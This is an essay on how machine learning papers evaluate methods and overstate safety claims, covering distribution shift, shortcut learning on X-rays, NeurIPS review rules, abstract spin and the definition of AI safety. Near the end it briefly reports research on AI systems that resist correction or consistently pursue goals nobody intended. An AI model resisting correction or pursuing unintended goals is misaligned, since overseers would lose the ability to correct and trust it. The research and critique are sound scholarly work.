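There is good evidence that model rankings can hold when the test set changes. Miller, Taori and colleagues (*Accuracy on the Line*, 2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested them both on data from the training source and on data from elsewhere. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other on a suitable scale, the models often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newer collection of similar pictures, the line explained 99.7 percent of the variation. For satellite images from later years, the figure was 98.4 percent.

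Scores carry over to new data less well than rankings do. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on a re-creation of ImageNet but kept their order. In one comparison from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), none of the 13 best models moved by more than one place. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better at classifying images, but not about how often they will be wrong elsewhere.

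Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one, they trained models to find tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital. Models with 95 percent accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent on the new one. In another, CIFAR-10 with simple random noise, the line explained only 44 percent of the variation.

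In those experiments, a trained model met new pictures of things it had already learned to classify. A researcher with a new method may instead want to know whether it will work when someone retrains it for another job. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, retrained 19 ImageNet models on six practical tasks. For models above 70 percent on ImageNet, they estimated how much an extra 10 points there was worth on each task, on a scale of 0 to 100:

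| Task | Gain for 10 extra points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Animals in camera traps | 1.1 |
| Melanoma | 0.5 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Land use from satellites | 0.0 |

A flat result could mean a task has no room for improvement. Fang and colleagues checked this on an eye disease task and found that more training data and more varied images still raised the score. They also noted that an earlier study, which found much better transfer, had used 12 datasets that all came from the web, as ImageNet did. Success across several benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence if the benchmarks have similar sources.

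Rankings are also stable only when the models learned from the same data, according to *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025). Language models learn from different data, so we should be more careful about assuming their rankings will carry over.

Even without a change of setting, a ranking from a few datasets can be partly luck. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of tables that contain text, estimates that two independent benchmarks of 54 datasets each would disagree about 7 percent of model pairs. Most papers use far fewer datasets. In a random sample of 103 papers from 2016 to 2021, more than 65 percent used three or fewer, according to Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*

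### Benchmarks that leave out the danger

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation in machine learning and found the same failures in many areas. Some failures, such as comparing a carefully tuned new method with a badly tuned old one, make a result wrong even on its own benchmark. Others stop a correct result from carrying over to related problems. Despite common concern, a decade of reusing popular test sets had caused little or no overfitting to them.

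Some models trained to recognise a collapsed lung on X-rays learned to detect chest drains. Doctors often treat the condition with a drain, and most of the training images of collapsed lungs showed one. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance on the remaining, clinically important cases fell by over 20 percent.

This kind of shortcut can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose 80 of 100 collapsed lungs in a test set have already been treated with a chest drain. A model that detects only drains finds those 80 and beats a model that examines the lung and finds 70. Among new patients, who have no drain yet, the first model finds none and the second may still find most. Testing on a second hospital's data wouldn't reveal the problem if its X-rays also came mostly from treated patients.

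Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many robustness benchmarks have this flaw. They call a benchmark misspecified if it is meant to test whether models rely on shortcuts but the shortcuts still work on its new data. They derived the conditions under which a change of data exposes a shortcut, and showed that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading datasets they checked still showed accuracy on the line. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Salaudeen uses the collapsed-lung case to explain why such benchmarks can't be trusted for safety-critical uses.

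This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' finding that model rankings stay the same under many changes of data. A benchmark's value as evidence depends on whether its change in data resembles the change that occurs in use. If the shortcuts still work on a hospital's new patients, a misspecified benchmark may still predict the right ranking. Researchers can't assume they will work on patients who haven't been treated yet.

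Averages can hide reversals in real hospital data as well as in the invented example. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared 1,800 models' accuracy on chest X-rays from familiar hospital systems with their accuracy on X-rays from a new one. Across all 71,433 images from the new system, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those images, or 77 percent, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar data tended to do worse on the subset.

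An algorithm chose those images to make the correlation as low as possible, so we shouldn't expect such a strong reversal to occur by chance in a hospital. But the reversal also appeared in models the researchers had kept out of the search, and it didn't appear in random subsets. It would be hard to tell in advance which patients are affected. One group of lung-lining conditions was only slightly more common in the subset (68 percent) than overall (61 percent).

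A better simplified test can still be small and easy to run. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses a collapsed-lung test of 100 patients, with 25 for each combination of disease and drain, and reports accuracy for the worst of the four groups. A model that relies only on drains would score close to zero. But with 25 patients per group, even a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate as high as about 11 percent.

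### Being right every time

Some uses need a model to be right consistently, which an average score doesn't measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model gets every question six times.

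The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, or 16 right answers in a row. If a model gets *c* of its 6 tries at a question right, the chance that 4 of those tries, picked at random, are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model with 5 right answers out of 6 has a single-try score of 83 percent on that question but a consistency score of only 5/15, or 33 percent. Multiplying the scores of the four variants gives the score for the family. On this measure, the five best models averaged 86 percent.

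Small differences in single-try accuracy also became large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency. Only two neighbouring pairs among the 18 models swapped places in the ranking. Single-try accuracy was thus a good surrogate for ranking the models by consistency, but a poor one for estimating how consistent each model is.

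A model's consistency over repeated tries can't be calculated from its average accuracy alone. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have answered a question correctly 16 times in a row about 70 percent of the time. The actual figure was 92.4 percent, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday requests. People got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, but the researchers didn't test them on repeated tries or on the variants.

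### What a paper may fairly say

Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to state what they want to conclude from a score, list what must be true for that to follow, look for evidence on each point, and narrow the conclusion to fit. We can apply this to SteadyNet, the invented training method that raised accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures:

| Evidence | Fair claim |
|---|---|
| The CIFAR-10 result alone | SteadyNet beats the earlier method on small pictures with this kind of noise |
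| Similar gains on many datasets from different sources | SteadyNet will probably help on other datasets like these |
| Those gains, and evidence that earlier methods' gains on the same datasets carried over to X-rays | SteadyNet will probably do better than the earlier method on X-rays, by an unknown amount |
| Fewer missed cases on stored X-rays from new hospitals, at the same rate of false alarms | SteadyNet finds more cases on stored X-rays from those hospitals |

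None of these supports the sentence "SteadyNet makes diagnosis safer", which would need a test with doctors and patients.

The CIFAR-10 result alone is enough for the authors to suggest testing SteadyNet on noisy X-rays. If they call it "robust", they should name the type of noise. An honest abstract could end with, "We tested only small photographs, and we don't know whether the improvement carries over to X-rays."

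## Why does the gap persist, and what do reviewers and venues check?

A paper like SteadyNet could state in one sentence that its tests used only small photographs. The main machine learning conferences encourage disclosing such limits, but nobody appears to have measured whether their reviewers insist on it.

### What the rules say

The NeurIPS conference requires authors to attach a checklist to every submission, and the organisers reject papers without one before review. In the item on claims, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether the main claims in the abstract and introduction reflect the paper's contributions and scope. Claims should match the results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. Authors may include "aspirational goals as motivation" if it is clear that the paper does not attain them.

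SteadyNet's abstract would probably pass, since it mentions pneumonia only as motivation. But it doesn't say that nobody has tried the method on an X-ray, and NeurIPS doesn't explain how clear authors have to be. A reviewer who knows CIFAR-10 will immediately see the gap between the motivation and the evaluation, but a hospital manager may not.

A less prominent rule fits the problem better. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook (2026) tells authors who choose a dataset to assess and communicate how well it represents their "intended population". Taken literally, this means SteadyNet should state that images of frogs and trucks don't represent patients.

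Authors fill in the NeurIPS checklist themselves, and few will answer "no" when asked if their claims are accurate. A "no" generally isn't grounds for rejection, though NeurIPS warns that reviewers will view one unfavorably on this question. NeurIPS is also inconsistent about how reviewers should use the checklist. The paper template says they will be asked to use it as one factor in their evaluation, but the handbook only tells them to "feel free" to use it.

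The rules treat harms and benefits differently. In its guidance on broader impacts, NeurIPS asks authors to discuss possible negative effects on society unless the link to their work is remote. For example, a paper on a general way to train neural networks needn't mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster. No item requires authors to support a benefit that is equally remote. Authors can therefore mention saving patients in the introduction to a paper on a general method and still treat the work as too basic to have foreseeable harms.

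Other conferences ask for less detail. ICML began requiring an impact statement in 2024, but offered authors a stock sentence saying they saw no consequences that needed highlighting. ICLR has for years asked reviewers whether a paper supports its claims, which covers explicit claims but not a paper's motivation.

There is little evidence on enforcement. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS 2024 trial of a language model that helped authors with their checklists. The tool might help an author notice a mismatch, but the trial doesn't show what reviewers do about one. Reviewers can also flag papers for ethics review, and they did so for 3.77 percent of submissions in 2023, according to a figure that Kou and colleagues cite. Those flags concerned problems such as bias, privacy and research integrity. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers,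 so someone could count how often reviewers object that a test doesn't fit the stated use.

### The broader impact statements of 2020

In 2020, NeurIPS tried a more demanding remedy by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences for society. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers who submitted theoretical work could write that it was not applicable.

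Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average length was 169 words, about one short paragraph. The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, and the rate depended heavily on the subject:

| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
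|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Authors wrote more about benefits than harms. Statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and only 37 percent contained any synonym of "limitation". Ashurst and colleagues call these counts a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit to hospitals without using any of the listed words.

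Their word counts also roughly indicate how many authors mentioned high-stakes uses. "Medical" was the most common word for an application area, appearing 238 times, and "safety" appeared 202 times. Because a statement could use a word more than once, at most 13 percent of statements used "medical" and at most 11 percent used "safety". The share that mentioned medicine in some form could be higher, because authors also wrote "healthcare" and "health".

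Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random sample of 300 statements. They grouped passages into themes as they read, stopped when further statements added little, and then counted the main themes. Efficiency was the most common type of impact, appearing in 30 percent of statements, followed by bias (24 percent), robustness and reliability (21 percent) and privacy (19 percent).

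Several of these are technical properties, such as robustness. Greater robustness may prevent crashes if the method ends up in a self-driving car, but Nanayakkara and colleagues found that authors didn't always connect technical properties to outcomes like this. Some named only a broad field that would benefit, without explaining how. Others gave detailed cases, such as the effects of their method on parole decisions. The researchers didn't count how many statements were specific overall, but they found that about 64 percent mentioned who might be affected, sometimes only as a field such as healthcare, and 10 percent mentioned when the effects might occur.

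The NeurIPS impact statement requirement got authors to write about the possible consequences of their work, which most of the influential papers sampled by Birhane and colleagues had not done. But NeurIPS didn't ask authors to test for those consequences, so they could meet the requirement by claiming another benefit without evidence.

Ashurst and colleagues blame weak incentives and limited guidance for the short statements. NeurIPS set no quality standard and told authors that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement. In a small survey of 50 researchers by Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault, most had spent less than two hours on theirs, and just under half had spent less than one. Weak incentives and limited guidance are a plausible explanation for the short lengths and hours, but nobody tested it, for example by varying the incentives.

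NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after a year. The organisers said that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and NeurIPS (2021) replaced the statement with the checklist after consulting dozens of researchers. The question about society now covered only negative impacts. Any discussion of them counted towards the page limit, though authors got an extra page.

### An old complaint

Machine learning researchers had criticised their field's writing before these reforms. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described four bad habits: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify what caused an improvement, using mathematics to impress, and misusing language. The last includes naming a technical property with a word that can suggest something grander, such as "robustness".

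Lipton and Steinhardt suggested that the field's rapid growth had left it short of experienced reviewers, and that researchers had incentives to put short-term success ahead of good scholarship. They supported their criticism with examples rather than counts, and offered these causes as speculation. Kou and colleagues add that grand claims persist because junior researchers cite the older work of senior ones. An author can then support a claim about safer hospitals by citing an earlier paper that makes the same claim.

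### Do reviewers prefer the standard test?

Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) argue in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* that reviewers often penalise realistic tests. They distinguish research that starts from a real problem, such as mapping crops from satellite images, from research that starts from a general method and tests it on standard datasets. If reviewers do penalise realistic tests, an ambitious author is better off combining a serious motive with a familiar benchmark.

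According to Rolnick and colleagues, reviewers commonly make four complaints about application-driven papers. They don't recognise the dataset and ask for results on a standard one, even when the paper's own data are published and of high quality. They call the application too narrow, sometimes dismissing a whole field such as healthcare or agriculture. They find the method too simple, though a hospital or farm may need a simple one. They also doubt that the method is new, because they assume someone would already have tried it if it worked so well.

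Asking for a standard benchmark is sometimes reasonable, because it helps a reviewer judge whether a method beats its rivals in general or only on data that the authors chose. But a method designed for satellite images may use information that ordinary photographs don't contain, in which case poor results on photographs of dogs would be weak evidence about how useful it is for studying crops.

Rolnick and colleagues argue from experience. They don't report how often reviewers make these complaints, or compare acceptance rates for papers of similar quality. Kou and colleagues cite one documented case from computer networking, a neighbouring field. A team that tried to depart from the usual technical framing had its papers repeatedly rejected as irrelevant or trivial, and then compromised on how it presented the work's impact on society. This case shows that the pressure exists in that field,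 but not how common it is.

Researchers could directly test the complaint that reviewers penalize papers for evaluating on medical data. They could write two versions of a paper on the same method, one with results on CIFAR-10 and one with results on hospital scans, and randomly assign reviewers to one or the other. If the hospital version got lower scores for equally good results, the complaint would have solid support.

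### Cost is enough to explain much of it

Even perfectly fair reviewers would leave authors with a reason to prefer standard tests, because realistic ones take longer. Suppose that a CIFAR-10 paper takes three months and has a 25 percent chance of acceptance, while a hospital version takes twelve. The number of accepted papers an author can expect per month is

acceptance rate / months of work

which is 0.25/3, or about 0.083, for the CIFAR-10 version. To match it, the hospital version would need an acceptance rate of 0.083 × 12, or 100 percent. These numbers are invented, but a realistic test could easily take four times as long if the authors have to find a partner hospital, get permission and label the scans. A sentence about pneumonia, by contrast, takes a minute to write.

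The extra time also affects careers. Rolnick and colleagues note that researchers who work on applications may publish fewer papers, and that hiring committees often don't know how to evaluate them. Students learn from experience or example that the standard approach is more likely to get into the major conferences.

Reviewers are short of time. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main conference in 2025, up 38 percent from 15,671 the year before (Zhong, 2026, *Want Better ML Reviews?*). In 2024, each senior person overseeing decisions was responsible for about 80 papers. Reviewers can check that one number in a table is higher than another much faster than they can check that a test fits a medical claim, which requires knowing something about medicine and thinking about how a clinic would use the model.

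The growth in submissions is well documented, but we are inferring its effect on how reviewers treat high-stakes claims. We expect overloaded reviewers to check papers' motivations less carefully, but reviewers may not have checked them carefully before the growth either.

Funding may add to the pressure, since authors can gain from claiming a social benefit whether or not it arrives. Kou and colleagues cite an analysis of US Department of Defense calls for research proposals, which found that "basic research" often served military aims. This is evidence that funders want useful results, but it doesn't show that a sentence about saving lives improves a paper's or a grant's chances.

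### Venues that expect something else

Some conferences ask for different evidence. For more than three decades, the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference (IAAI) has focused on applications that are already in use and have measurable benefits. Kou and colleagues say that IAAI papers typically support social claims with more varied evidence than papers at the main conferences do. NeurIPS, ICML and others have categories for applied work, but Kou and colleagues think even papers in those categories tend to rely only on standard datasets. They give no counts to support either judgement.

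SAFECOMP, a conference on the safety, reliability and security of computer systems, serves safety engineers, who are used to hazard analyses and to arguments that a whole system keeps each hazard within limits. Papers written for them still might not test the use they name. Askarpour and colleagues found in their count that safety researchers mostly used machine learning as a tool for analysing safety and less often examined systems that contain it. Nobody appears to have compared how often papers at IAAI, SAFECOMP and NeurIPS test the use they name.

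Sending all applied work to specialised venues could also isolate it from the rest of the field, a risk Rolnick and colleagues warn of even though they value such venues. Someone who develops training methods and reads only NeurIPS papers might never learn that the methods fail on hospital scans.

NeurIPS has taken a step towards these other standards. For 2026, it lets authors label a submission "Use-Inspired" and gives reviewers guidance on judging such papers (NeurIPS, 2026). The use must come from the existing needs of people outside the conference, and the task, methods and metrics should fit those needs. Reviewers should expect unfamiliar datasets and welcome those that the authors justify. The guidance closely resembles what Rolnick and colleagues proposed two years earlier.

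This should help authors who already run realistic tests, but SteadyNet's authors can avoid it because authors choose the label and reviewers can't change it. NeurIPS expects most papers to be "General". Reviewers of those papers ask whether the evidence supports the claims, but they aren't told to ask whether the design fits the use described in the paper's opening sentence.

### Should authors have to defend their social claims?

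Kou and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should treat a social claim like any other claim to knowledge, stating it precisely and supporting it with evidence and reasoning. They say reviewers currently scrutinise claims about a model's performance but let through claims about its benefits to society without a comparable check.

Some researchers would say that this isn't their job, because they are trained to build general methods, they can't predict who will use them, and experienced readers know not to take the introduction too seriously. Kou and colleagues reply that papers have other readers too, and that there is a middle ground between becoming a social scientist and doing nothing. They argue that outside demands can improve science, citing AIDS activists in the 1980s who objected to clinical trials that included only very similar patients. The activists' pressure helped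 establish a second type of trial, closer to ordinary medical practice.

The middle ground is a good answer because reviewers can reasonably ask an author who writes that a method makes diagnosis safer to explain why, and the author can avoid the question by leaving the claim out. The AIDS example is less convincing for basic research. Those trials were already testing treatments on patients, so the activists were asking for a better version of a test that had to happen anyway. The work on SteadyNet may be years away from involving any patient.

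Another objection is that authors could simply delete their social claims. Kou and colleagues reply that this would only leave the claims implicit, and so harder to challenge, because universities and funders reward impact and readers will assume that the work is useful anyway.

This reply seems too strong. Deleting "SteadyNet makes diagnosis safer" would remove a false impression without losing anything useful, and authors can't be responsible for everything readers might assume. But deleting the motive as well would hide why the authors cared about noisy images. It would be better to keep the motive and state what remains untested.

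The last objection is that accountability is too difficult. Kou and colleagues use a definition of accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to others, who can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Machine learning researchers have no such relationship with the people their methods eventually affect, and it is hard to trace an injury back to a sentence in a paper. Kou and colleagues accept this, but answer that an unsolved problem may still be solvable, and call giving up "intellectual laziness".

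Reviewers can judge whether a claim has support without tracing an injury to it. The claim "SteadyNet makes diagnosis safer" would be unsupported even if nobody were ever hurt. Borderline phrases such as "paves the way for safer diagnosis" are harder to judge, as the audit example showed, but reviewers already make difficult judgements about novelty and significance.

Kou and colleagues suggest that researchers could start by building a catalogue of common social claims, with examples and the evidence that usually supports each type. Researchers could also draw a diagram linking each claim in a paper to its evidence. For SteadyNet, the diagram for "copes with noisy images" would link to the CIFAR-10 experiment, but the one for "makes diagnosis safer" would have no evidence to link to. The whole case rests on argument, and nobody has yet shown that such diagrams would change what authors write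 or what reviewers accept.

### Proposals for changing reviews

The most concrete list of new rules concerns style. Rangarajan and Krishnan, who measured the rise in sensational language, propose seven standards that NeurIPS could try in 2027:

| Proposed standard | Likely effect on safety-critical framing |
|---|---|
| At most two new acronyms per abstract, apart from approved terms | None |
| A minimum level of readability | Little, since a readable abstract can still overclaim |
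| Stricter rules for citations | Some |
| Figures and tables that make sense on their own | Little |
| A summary in plain language | Some, in either direction |
| A glossary of the paper's acronyms | None |
| Free software for checking the other standards | Depends on what it checks |

The citation rule would require every reference beyond three core ones to support a specific claim. This would discourage authors from citing several papers on self-driving cars just to make a general method look relevant. But an author could still cite one accurate source to show that driving errors can kill people, then test the method on CIFAR-10, a general image-classification dataset.

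Authors writing a plain-language summary might say that they tested on small pictures of animals and vehicles, or they might be tempted to promise the public safer hospitals. NeurIPS already asks for a short lay summary of each accepted paper, so someone could check which happens more often. None of the seven standards covers whether a test fits the stated motive, and SteadyNet's short, readable abstract could meet all of them.

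Rolnick and colleagues want at least some reviewers of an applied paper to know the relevant field, partly to catch authors who give only "lip-service to impact". Finding such reviewers can be hard because keyword-based matching software can fail to distinguish a forest of trees from a "random forest", a standard statistical method.

Zhong doubts that better guidance will work without rewards and penalties. Conferences have begun to punish the worst reviewers. CVPR 2025 rejected 19 papers that it would otherwise have accepted, because their authors had neglected their reviewing duties, and NeurIPS now reserves the right to do the same. But these penalties target people who abandon their reviews or write very poor ones. They don't apply to a reviewer who writes a polite, punctual report but never asks how CIFAR-10 is relevant to pneumonia.

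Zhong proposes a system of points that researchers would earn by reviewing and spend at several conferences. A standard review might earn one point, and an outstanding one three more. An author could spend 50 points to request an extra expert on a disputed paper, and the expert would receive the points. For a paper on X-rays, the expert could be someone who works with radiologists. The points would improve checks on social claims only if conferences counted such checks as part of a good review. No conference has tested the scheme, and Zhong offers it as a direction for organisers to adapt.

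NeurIPS could make a smaller change that addresses safety-critical framing directly, by adding a question to its checklist: if the abstract or introduction names a use, where does the paper test that use or say that it hasn't? SteadyNet could answer by pointing to one sentence. The organisers already run randomised experiments on the review process, so they could give the question to half of the authors and compare the two groups' final abstracts.

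## What does the gap do to the credibility of safety research?

Authors who mention hospitals and self-driving cars without testing for either may do three kinds of harm. Readers may think a method is closer to use than it is. They may no longer be able to infer much about a paper from the word "safety". They may also start to doubt safety research that deserves their trust. Researchers have studied the first harm in randomised experiments, though only with medical texts. The evidence on the other two is indirect.

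### Do readers believe what abstracts suggest?

In the most relevant experiment, Isabelle Boutron and colleagues (2014) took abstracts of cancer trials that had favourable conclusions even though the treatment had no statistically significant effect on the main outcome. Medical researchers call this spin. Spin can involve emphasising a secondary result, for example, or a subgroup of patients who seemed to benefit.

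Boutron's team wrote a second version of each abstract without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with spin or one without, and asked for ratings from 0 to 10. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* gives the averages:

| Question | With spin | Without spin | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the treatment benefit patients? | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.03 |
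| How rigorous were the methods? | 4.5 | 5.1 | 0.034 |
| Would you like to read the full article? | 5.1 | 4.3 | 0.029 |
| How important is the study? | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.18 |
| Would another trial be interesting? | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.061 |

Clinicians who read the spin thought better of the treatment but worse of the trial, so at least some of them probably noticed a problem. The effect on perceived benefit was small and uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35 points.

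To get a sense of its size, suppose we pick one clinician at random from each group. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the chance that the one who read spin gives the higher rating is

P = Φ(*d* / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²))

where *d* is the difference between the averages, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two groups, and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The confidence interval implies standard deviations of about 2.8, which makes P about 57 percent. With no effect it would be 50 percent.

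Spin had a larger effect in news stories. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of spin*, which tested 900 readers, readers gave stories about pre-clinical research an average rating for likely benefit of 7.5 with spin and 5.8 without. By the same formula, P is about 68 percent. The result for stories about early trials in patients was almost identical.

Papers that use bolder language also tend to get more attention from other researchers. In *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "unprecedented" and "alarming", appeared in 136,615 abstracts from *Nature*, *Science* and *PNAS*. Papers with about two more promotional words in the abstract received 9 to 14 percent more citations a year. The lower figure is adjusted for journal,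 year, broad field and several other features. The researchers couldn't adjust for the quality of the findings, and better findings may lead to both stronger language and more citations.

Expert reviewers don't seem to reward promotional language equally in every paper. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, studied 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications* together with their reviews. Promotional language was associated with more positive reviews for highly novel papers, but with more disagreement among reviewers for moderately novel ones. The journal accepted all these papers, so the study can't show whether promotional language helps a paper get accepted.

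### How far the medical results carry over

Unlike spin in a report of a cancer trial, SteadyNet's abstract doesn't misrepresent the paper's own results. Its CIFAR-10 scores are accurate, and it is right that a missed case of pneumonia can be fatal. It misleads only readers who assume that the scores are evidence about pneumonia detection.

Most machine learning researchers would not assume this, but a hospital manager, a journalist or an official might. The trials with news stories found a larger effect, which is some reason to worry more about readers outside the field. But those trials also used different texts and treatments, so we can't attribute the difference to the readers.

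*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* found the kind of spin studied in medical research in some papers on machine learning models that make predictions about cancer. The review examined what authors wrote but not how readers responded.

A direct experiment would be easy to run. Researchers could show people SteadyNet's abstract with or without its opening sentences about X-rays, and ask how likely the method is to help a hospital. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups whose ratings have a standard deviation *s*, each group needs about

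*n* = 15.7 × (*s*/*d*)²

people. For an effect as large as the one in the cancer experiment, this is about 250 per group. It would be worth recruiting machine learning researchers and hospital managers separately, since we expect them to respond differently.

### What counts as safety research?

The label "safety" can lose meaning even if no one is misled about any particular paper. If it covers almost any work on making models more reliable, a funder who reads that safety research has doubled can't tell which kinds of work have increased.

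Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a broad definition of AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. In November 2023, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined an AI term with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666, plus another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them by the risk each one addressed. The table lists the most common risks first.

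| Risk | Example of research on it |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifying damaged pictures correctly |
| Lack of monitoring | Explaining how a model reached its answer |
| System misspecification | Making a model forget data it shouldn't have used |
| Lack of control enforcement | Training a model to follow people's instructions |
| Unsafe exploration | Preventing a robot from trying dangerous actions as it learns |
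| Adversarial attacks | Defending a classifier against altered inputs |
| Non-stationary distributions | Coping with data that change over time |
| Undesirable behaviour | Designing an AI that doesn't resist correction |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh object to the idea that AI safety is mainly about preventing human extinction. They argue that this idea may exclude researchers with other concerns, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction risk against safety measures in general. They prefer to see AI safety as a continuation of the safety engineering that protects airplanes and power plants.

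The comparison with engineering is reasonable for the papers' topics, since a hospital needs a classifier that copes with noise, but it is less convincing for their evidence, because aviation engineers have to show how often a failure will occur. The most common category, noise and outliers, includes work on detecting misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, and the usual tests for this work often don't measure the claimed ability.

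The way the researchers selected papers also limits what they can show. Searching for "robust" made them likely to find that robustness is a large part of safety. They excluded papers whose stated motivation didn't include a clear need for safe AI, so a paper's framing helped determine whether it was included. They also excluded papers too specific to one application to offer wider lessons. SteadyNet might well have qualified because of its opening sentences, while a careful study of pneumonia detection at a few hospitals might not have.

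Estimates of the size of the field depend heavily on how AI safety is defined. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) included explainability, robustness, fairness and privacy, and more than 3,000 of the papers they counted from 1985 to 2019 had "machine learning" as a keyword. Silva used a much narrower definition and found only 34 safety papers at ten conferences in 2020. Different years and venues explain some of the gap, but anyone who quotes a figure should say which definition it uses.

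Critics worry that a broad label makes safetywashing easier, since authors can call ordinary robustness work safety research without showing that it prevents any harm. A narrow label wouldn't solve this, because a paper about catastrophic risk can also use a poor test. It would help more if authors named the failure they want to prevent and reported whether they had measured it. We don't have a survey of what readers now take "safety" to mean, so the claim that the word has lost meaning is based on how researchers use it.

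### Who works with whom

Safety research could also lose credibility with people in neighbouring fields. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 published at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the selected papers.

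A reported 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. We would expect about half if researchers from the two groups paired up at random, so the separation is real. But people usually write papers with others who study the same thing. We would need the same figure for two other neighbouring specialties to know whether safety and ethics are unusually separate.

Some other results are less stark. Fifty-one percent of the authors had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also measured the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of up to five collaborations. It was 16.9 percent for a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 23.6 percent for two safety researchers, and only 15.0 percent for two ethics researchers.

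In one co-authorship study, the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, and the researchers warn that the links between the two fields depend on a few people. But when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the whole network, in which a few people have very many co-authors.

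None of these figures measures trust. An ethics researcher may read and believe safety papers without writing one, and two co-authors may disagree about which risks are serious. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't capture every kind of intellectual exchange. A survey asking researchers in each field to rate the same papers, with and without safety framing, would provide much better evidence about credibility.

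### The "hot mess" paper

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues), presented at ICLR in 2026, shows how a bold conclusion can get more attention than the experiment behind it. The paper asks whether very capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess", acting so erratically that they serve no goal at all. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, notes in the introduction that people already use AI to write critical software and set bail.

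They usually had each model attempt the same task at least 30 times, then split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are completely inconsistent scores 1.

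They tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about how an AI would behave in risky situations. They also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure. In all these settings, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Results for model size were mixed. In one family of models, the larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though that trend was noisy.

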